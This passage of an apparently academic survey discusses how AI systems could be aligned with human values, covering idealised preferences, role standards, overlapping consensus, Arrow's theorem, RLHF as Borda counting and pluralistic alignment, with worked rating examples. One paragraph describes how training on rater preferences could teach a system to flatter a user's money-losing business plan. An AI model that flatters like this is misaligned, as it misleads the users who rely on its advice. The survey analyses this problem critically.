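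Kluckhohn's universals may be necessary for a group to survive without being moral truths in the realist's sense. A group whose members could kill each other for any reason would probably not last long. This supports the conditional claim that people who want to live together need rules about killing, and Dewey could accept that claim as a tested value judgment. But the claim does not show whom the rules ought to protect, since a group can survive for centuries while letting its members kill outsiders.

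### What people would value if they knew more

Another response to mistaken and adapted values is to ask what people would value under better conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging acts by how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake and is consistent.

The philosopher Peter Railton applied a similar idea to a person's own good in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him.

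The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity in 2004. He proposed that an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wants agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

Gabriel accepts that informed preferences would remove many errors, but he points out that designers would have to correct the preferences they observe and could no longer rely on observation alone. Following Hume, he adds that a person can be well informed, reason well about how to reach her goals and still want to harm herself or others. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which other goals are worthless.

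No existing value scale measures idealised values, because no respondent is fully informed and has finished reflecting. Researchers could only measure how people's answers change as they learn more, then extrapolate. Suppose a group rates the importance of animal welfare at an average of 4 out of 7. The average rises to 5 after an hour of evidence about farming, and to 5.2 after a second hour. If every further hour added a fifth as much as the one before, the average would approach 5.25. But a third hour, on food prices, might lower it to 4 again, and a group that learned about prices first might end up with a different average. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant, and that decision depends partly on what matters.

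Moral Graph Elicitation, described in the previous section, comes closer than ordinary scales to showing what ought to be served, because it asks participants whether a person in a story has become wiser. But participants judge with the knowledge they already have, so their answers show what they now consider wiser, which is still a conceived value.

### A science of values for AI

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay want AI systems to start from what science can establish about human values. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), they trace many of these values to emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, and the rest to human thought and thousands of years of cultural history. For the emotional systems, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven, which includes seeking (the drive to explore) and fear. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018),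 a related paper, adds specifically human behaviour such as storytelling and gift giving.

Knowledge of what people value would give an AI system a better first guess about what they want, so it would need fewer examples to learn a particular person's values and might do less harm while learning. But the first guess is only as good as the research behind it. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, point to low replication rates in several sciences and propose a joint effort to repeat the key studies of human values. They also acknowledge deep disagreements, such as whether emotions are inherited programmes or mostly products of social inference.

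Better science would make value learning more accurate, but it could not show which values an AI system should serve. For example, rage is one of Panksepp and Biven's seven emotional systems. A perfect understanding of rage would let an AI system predict what an angry man wants to do to his neighbour, but it would not provide a reason to refuse to help him.

### Standards for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system serving one person in a particular task or role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore follow the ideal of a good assistant, rather than the user's preferences or human values as a whole. When people rate an assistant's replies, their ratings are evidence about standards such as harmlessness. A model trained on those ratings learns an approximation of the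 standards, even if its developers describe this as learning what people prefer.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a reply that praises a user's business plan to one that points out that the plan will lose money. A system trained to satisfy these preferences would learn to flatter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could say that the raters had misjudged what a good assistant does. This seems right, but a developer can recognise the mistake only if her own idea of what a good assistant does doesn't come from the ratings alone.

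People also disagree about what roles require. A good adviser might tell a daughter what her parents expect in some families and ask what she wants in others. A role can also be unjust, as a slave's was, so performing it well is not always good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should negotiate the standards, but this again raises the problem of how people with different values can reach agreement.

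### Principles that people with different values can accept

Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone, and that building it into AI would impose that person's values on people who reject them. He therefore looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons. One person might support a right to food because she thinks human life is sacred, and another because he thinks such rights reduce suffering. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

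Human rights are Gabriel's leading example, though he sees limits to them. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is not obvious what they require of a chatbot.

Existing codes of AI ethics do not yet show a consensus. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents, which found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But interpretations of these principles differed between documents, companies wrote many of them, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. The shared word "fairness" may hide the same disagreement that led Atari and colleagues to replace fairness with equality and proportionality.

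Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own beliefs or position in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off. Behind the veil, the 97 people in the earlier example could not favour themselves, because none of them would know which group they belonged to. But the choice is hypothetical, so surveys cannot measure it, and people who try to imagine it may still be influenced by their actual values.

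Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, rather than from facts alone. This conviction supplies the "ought" that Hume's argument requires. He would also limit oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them, so wide support is not enough to justify a practice. A survey could still test whether people accept a proposed principle, understand it in the same way and continue to accept it after seeing it in use, though most value scales do not measure any of this.

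Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the position in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They object to aligning AI with users' intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither approach gives enough guidance or justifies a system's conduct to the people it affects. The same objection would apply to standards that a developer alone wrote for its assistant. Gabriel and Keeling instead favour principles that come from a fair process.

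*Positive Alignment* (2026) is about AI for human flourishing. Gabriel had earlier discussed a similar goal, people's objective well-being. He thought disagreement about it was fairly narrow, since most people accept that health, security, education and social relationships are part of a good life. A system with this goal would be less likely to help people harm themselves. But he pointed out that something can be in a person's interest without being right; theft, for example, sometimes benefits the thief.

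People who agree on the parts of a good life can still disagree about how to weigh them. In a study by Tafarodi and colleagues, for example, Chinese students mentioned a successful career far more often than Japanese students did. If a user asks whether to take a promotion that would leave her little time for her friends, a system that aims at her flourishing still has to decide how much her career and her friendships should each count.

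## Who counts, on what scale, and how the answers are combined

People disagree about how to weigh the parts of a good life, so an AI system that serves many of them needs some way to combine their answers. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) divides this task into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to turn many people's values into one collective ordering or choice).

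Baum argues that designers have to make all three decisions at the start and cannot leave them to the system. A system could survey people about who should count, but somebody must first decide whom to survey. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### One survey, several winners

Suppose a user asks an assistant what to cook for a family dinner. Reply X is a beef recipe, Y is a beef recipe with a vegetarian alternative, and Z is a vegetarian recipe. Three groups of equal size rate each reply from 1 to 7, and the members of each group agree on every rating.

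| | X: beef | Y: both | Z: vegetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Group B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Group C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average rating | **4.33** | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Average standardised rating | −0.35 | **0.24** | 0.11 |
| Average rating if C is three times as large | 3.80 | 3.80 | **4.00** |
| Average standardised rating if C is three times as large | −0.70 | 0.14 | **0.56** |

With equal groups, X has the highest average. But A's ratings are much more spread out than the others', which gives A more influence on the average. If the analyst standardises the ratings by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, Y comes first. Y also wins by pairwise majorities, because B and C prefer it to X, and A and B prefer it to Z.

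If C has three times as many people as A or B, Z wins by all three methods. C then makes up 60% of the population, so it wins every majority vote by itself.

### Standing

If the three groups are countries and C is the largest, Z wins when every person counts equally, but X or Y wins when every country counts equally. Baum compares this choice to the United States Senate, where each state has two senators whatever its population. This protects small states from being outvoted, but it gives each of their residents more influence. The World Values Survey does not interview people in proportion to population, so researchers who pool its answers without weights give a person in a small country, by default, more say than a person in a large one.

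Designers may also exclude some people without meaning to. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and most value surveys include only adults. Baum thinks leaving children out may matter little where parents look after their interests, but young people's values can differ from their parents'. He also asks whether to exclude violent criminals, and warns that ideas about who is unfit to take part have changed greatly.

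Future people cannot answer surveys. A system could learn how much living people care about them, but the result would depend heavily on the method. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. If future people were instead counted in their own right, there could be so many of them that living people would have almost no say.

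Animals show preferences through their behaviour, but a human has to interpret it. Baum and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) both consider letting people represent those who cannot speak for themselves. In the dinner example, suppose the designer adds cattle as a fourth group with the same weight as the others, and a representative rates replies X, Y and Z at 1, 4 and 7 on their behalf. These ratings, which the cattle cannot confirm or correct, change the winner to Z, with an average of 4.25 against 3.75 for Y and 3.50 for X.

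AI systems might one day have a claim to standing too. Baum points out that they can be copied in large numbers, so if every copy had a vote, whoever made the copies could outvote everyone else.

### Measurement and the meaning of a 7

The designer must first choose between conceived and operative values, which can conflict. In Baum's example, an environmentalist drives fast, so a self-driving car that copied her driving would use more energy than one that asked her how she ought to drive.

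Even if the designer uses only ratings, the choice between beef and both recipes depends on how group A's people use the rating scale. Their 7 might reflect an unusually strong preference or an extreme response style. Suppose they place every answer twice as far from the midpoint of 4 as the other groups would. Correcting for this changes their ratings to 5.5, 3 and 2.5. Y then has the highest average, at 4.00, and X and Z tie at 3.83.

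Some values do not fit on such a scale. Baum discusses protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who thinks that killing animals for food is always wrong can give the beef recipe only a 1, the same rating as someone who finds it dull. If the designer gave protected values infinite weight, the system would have no way to decide between two people with opposite ones.

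People can also exaggerate to get the reply they want. If C's people rated the replies 1, 1 and 7 instead of 3, 4 and 5, their favourite, Z, would have the highest average. Conitzer and colleagues note that a median can be harder to manipulate. Suppose two people rate a reply 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person answers 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

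Besides manipulating the answers, people could try to change a society's values to influence AI systems that follow them, as Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. According to GCRI, the institute where Baum works, they could even try to change who belongs to the society, for example through fertility policy.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

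A designer who distrusts the numbers could use only the order in which each person ranks the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that he wanted a procedure to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** it always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
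- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers X to Y, it puts X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its order for X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No procedure based on rankings meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people chooses among three or more options.

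Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose C's people rated the replies 4, 3 and 5, and so preferred beef to both recipes. A and C would then prefer X to Y, A and B would prefer Y to Z, and B and C would prefer Z to X. Whichever reply the system gave, a majority would prefer another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Standardised ratings always produce an ordering, but they fail a version of independence that applies to ratings. If B and C both raised their rating of Z to 7, X would move ahead of Y, although nobody had changed their rating of X or Y. The change increases the spread of B's and C's ratings, so standardising shrinks their preference for Y over X.

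Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the theorem that designers should relax independence, which leaves many usable rules for collective choice. But those rules can give different results. In their example, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting methods (Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs) each produce a different winner.

Arrow considered only rankings because he thought it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. If ratings are comparable between people, the theorem does not rule out adding them. Adding ratings always produces an ordering, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, and the order of X and Y depends only on the ratings of X and Y. It requires only that differences be comparable, so that a step from 3 to 5 means the same for everyone. If B's people added a point to all their ratings, every reply's total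 would rise by the same amount and the order would stay the same.

Numbers are not enough without this comparability. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a study of how to share limits on household solar power, cites Amartya Sen's result that the impossibility remains if each person's numbers have their own zero and unit.

Comparable ratings also allow more than one rule. If people's levels of satisfaction are comparable, a designer could choose the reply that is best for whoever likes it least. The lowest rating is 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z, so X wins, even if C is three times as large and Z has the highest average. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recommends work by the economist Kevin Roberts on which rules each degree of comparability allows. To choose among those rules, a designer must decide how much the worst-off should count.

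### Why measurement invariance is not enough

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) defines degrees of comparability by how people turn their inner satisfaction into reported numbers. Differences are comparable if everyone multiplies their satisfaction by the same amount, even if they then add different constants. If everyone also adds the same constant, levels are comparable too.

The model used to test measurement invariance is x = τ + λξ + error, where the loading λ is the multiplier and the intercept τ is the constant. Metric invariance therefore corresponds to comparable differences, and scalar invariance to comparable levels. If a questionnaire fails these tests, the designer has a reason not to average its ratings across groups.

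Answers can pass the tests and still not be comparable, because the tests cannot detect a response style that affects every item in the same way. If A's people double the spread of all their answers, the data look the same as if their values varied twice as much, since 2λ × ξ equals λ × 2ξ. But X wins in one case and Y in the other. The tests also compare groups, so they can miss differences in how individuals within a group use the scale.

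Even a perfect measure of ξ would show only how strongly people hold a value. Two people might value good food equally, but a disappointing dinner could matter far more to the one who eats alone every other night. To add up benefits and harms, the designer needs to compare what is at stake for each person. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), when and how such comparisons are justified is an open question.

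### How preference learning already combines people's answers

Many developers combine people's preferences without choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model that gives each reply a score. They then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

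where *r*(*a*) is the score of reply *a* and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). A one-point lead means that people choose *a* 73% of the time. The model has one score per reply for everybody, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared preference.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ and the data do not record who made each comparison, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count here is how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every reply any score.

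The result holds because the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their actual win rates.

In the dinner example with equal groups, two thirds of people prefer Y to X, two thirds prefer Y to Z and two thirds prefer Z to X. The best-fitting scores are 0.47 for Y, 0 for Z and −0.47 for X. With these scores, the model predicts that Y beats X 72% of the time and beats Z 62% of the time. The observed figure is 67% in both cases, which is the average of the two predictions. Y wins, and the model doesn't include the rating of 2 that people in group A gave it.

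The comparisons also cannot show which reply has the highest average rating. If A had rated X 4 instead of 7, everyone would have made the same comparisons, but Y's average would have been higher than X's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such data. The Borda order matches the order of the averages under some conditions, such as when the differences between people's ratings and a reply's average follow the same pattern for every reply and are independent between replies.

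The main example Siththaranjan and colleagues give is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If 80% of students each lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain ten, mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme views can be dangerous.

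*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems, including that near-duplicate replies can change the winner. Suppose the set of replies includes two paraphrases of Z that everyone likes slightly less than Z. Z beats both paraphrases, which raises its average win rate from 50% to 75%, above Y's 67%. This could easily happen with a language model, which often writes the same answer in several ways. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that resemble many others, but this requires someone to define resemblance.

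Real reward models also can't score every reply independently. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that some simple reward models can rank two replies in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. Voting rules such as the Borda count always rank the two correctly in that case.

Better data would solve part of the problem. If each person makes two comparisons and developers record which comparisons came from the same person, the developers can, under certain conditions, work out how many people hold each pattern of preferences. They could then apply any aggregation rule they choose.

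### Choosing one rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. In one proposal, several people rank the same replies, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each reply, and a rule combines the predictions. The Moral Machine's voting procedure was an early version of this idea.

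An explicit rule lets outsiders see how the system treats disagreement and object to it. If the dinner assistant's developers said they used Borda counting, A's people could object that this method ignores how much they dislike Y. Social choice theory can help developers predict such complaints, but the example with 23 voters shows that the theory does not supply a single correct rule.

Some rules carry less risk than others. Halpern and colleagues measure this risk by distortion, which is the highest average benefit any choice could achieve divided by the average benefit the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. They assume that each person makes one comparison and follows the logistic model above, where η sets how sharply choices depend on benefits. For large η, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, and the Borda winner's distortion can be at least twice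 that.

A maximal lottery reaches the lower limit. It chooses replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other reply or mixture of replies would beat it on average in pairwise votes. In the original dinner example it always picks Y, because Y beats both alternatives. In Condorcet's cycle it picks each reply a third of the time. Some developers may not want answers that depend on chance, but in a cycle a fixed answer would favour one group without any basis in the rankings.

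### Representing more than one view

A system need not give everyone the same answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralism:

- An **Overton** pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A **steerable** model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
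- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

For the dinner question, an Overton reply would look much like Y, which A's people rate only 2. Presenting several views is therefore also a choice that some people dislike. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding this badly can create false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give Overton replies, whereas an earlier method combined several models.

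A distributional model would give each recipe a third of the time. The average rating would be 3.78, slightly above Y's 3.67 but below X's 4.33. Sorensen and colleagues think such models are mainly useful for simulating or studying a population. The models are less suitable for giving advice, because a harmful opinion held by 10% of people would appear in about 10% of answers.

A steerable model could give each group its favourite recipe, for an average rating of 5.67, which is higher than any single reply achieves. Each group gets its first choice whether or not the groups' ratings are comparable. But the model needs information about what each user wants. If it infers this from a user's nationality, it may stereotype her, since most of the variation in Schwartz's values lies within countries.

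The perspective can also belong to an organisation. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed the decision processes of different organisations. In one field, some models followed the process much better than others, but their decisions were about equally accurate. Someone who checked only the decisions could therefore miss that a model was applying the wrong values.

### Serving each user within shared limits

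Personalisation steers a system towards an individual user's preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as a form of steerable pluralism. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's preferences from a few of her choices by relating them to patterns found in other users. They also report concerns that such systems could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. These concerns have led to calls for limits on personalisation.

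Sorensen and colleagues likewise support customisation only within guardrails. This arrangement is attractive because people with different everyday preferences, such as what to eat for dinner, could each follow their own. Conitzer and colleagues consider extending the idea to countries or groups, each building a separate system from its own members' feedback. They warn that systems with different goals might conflict, and that some institutions, such as a national government, need one system for everybody.

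Personalisation also gives standing only to the user. Baum makes this point about self-driving cars that learn from their passengers, who may prefer to travel fast even though other people breathe the exhaust. Likewise, if the dinner assistant gives people in A beef recipes, it gives no standing to cattle or to people in C who object to what others eat.

The shared limits are meant to protect such outsiders, but they have to be the same for every user, so a designer setting them again has to decide who counts and how to compare and combine their interests. Principles that people can accept for different reasons would settle some cases, such as recipes that could poison a guest. They are unlikely to settle whether the assistant may recommend beef, because A's people and a representative for the cattle have little reason to accept the same rule.
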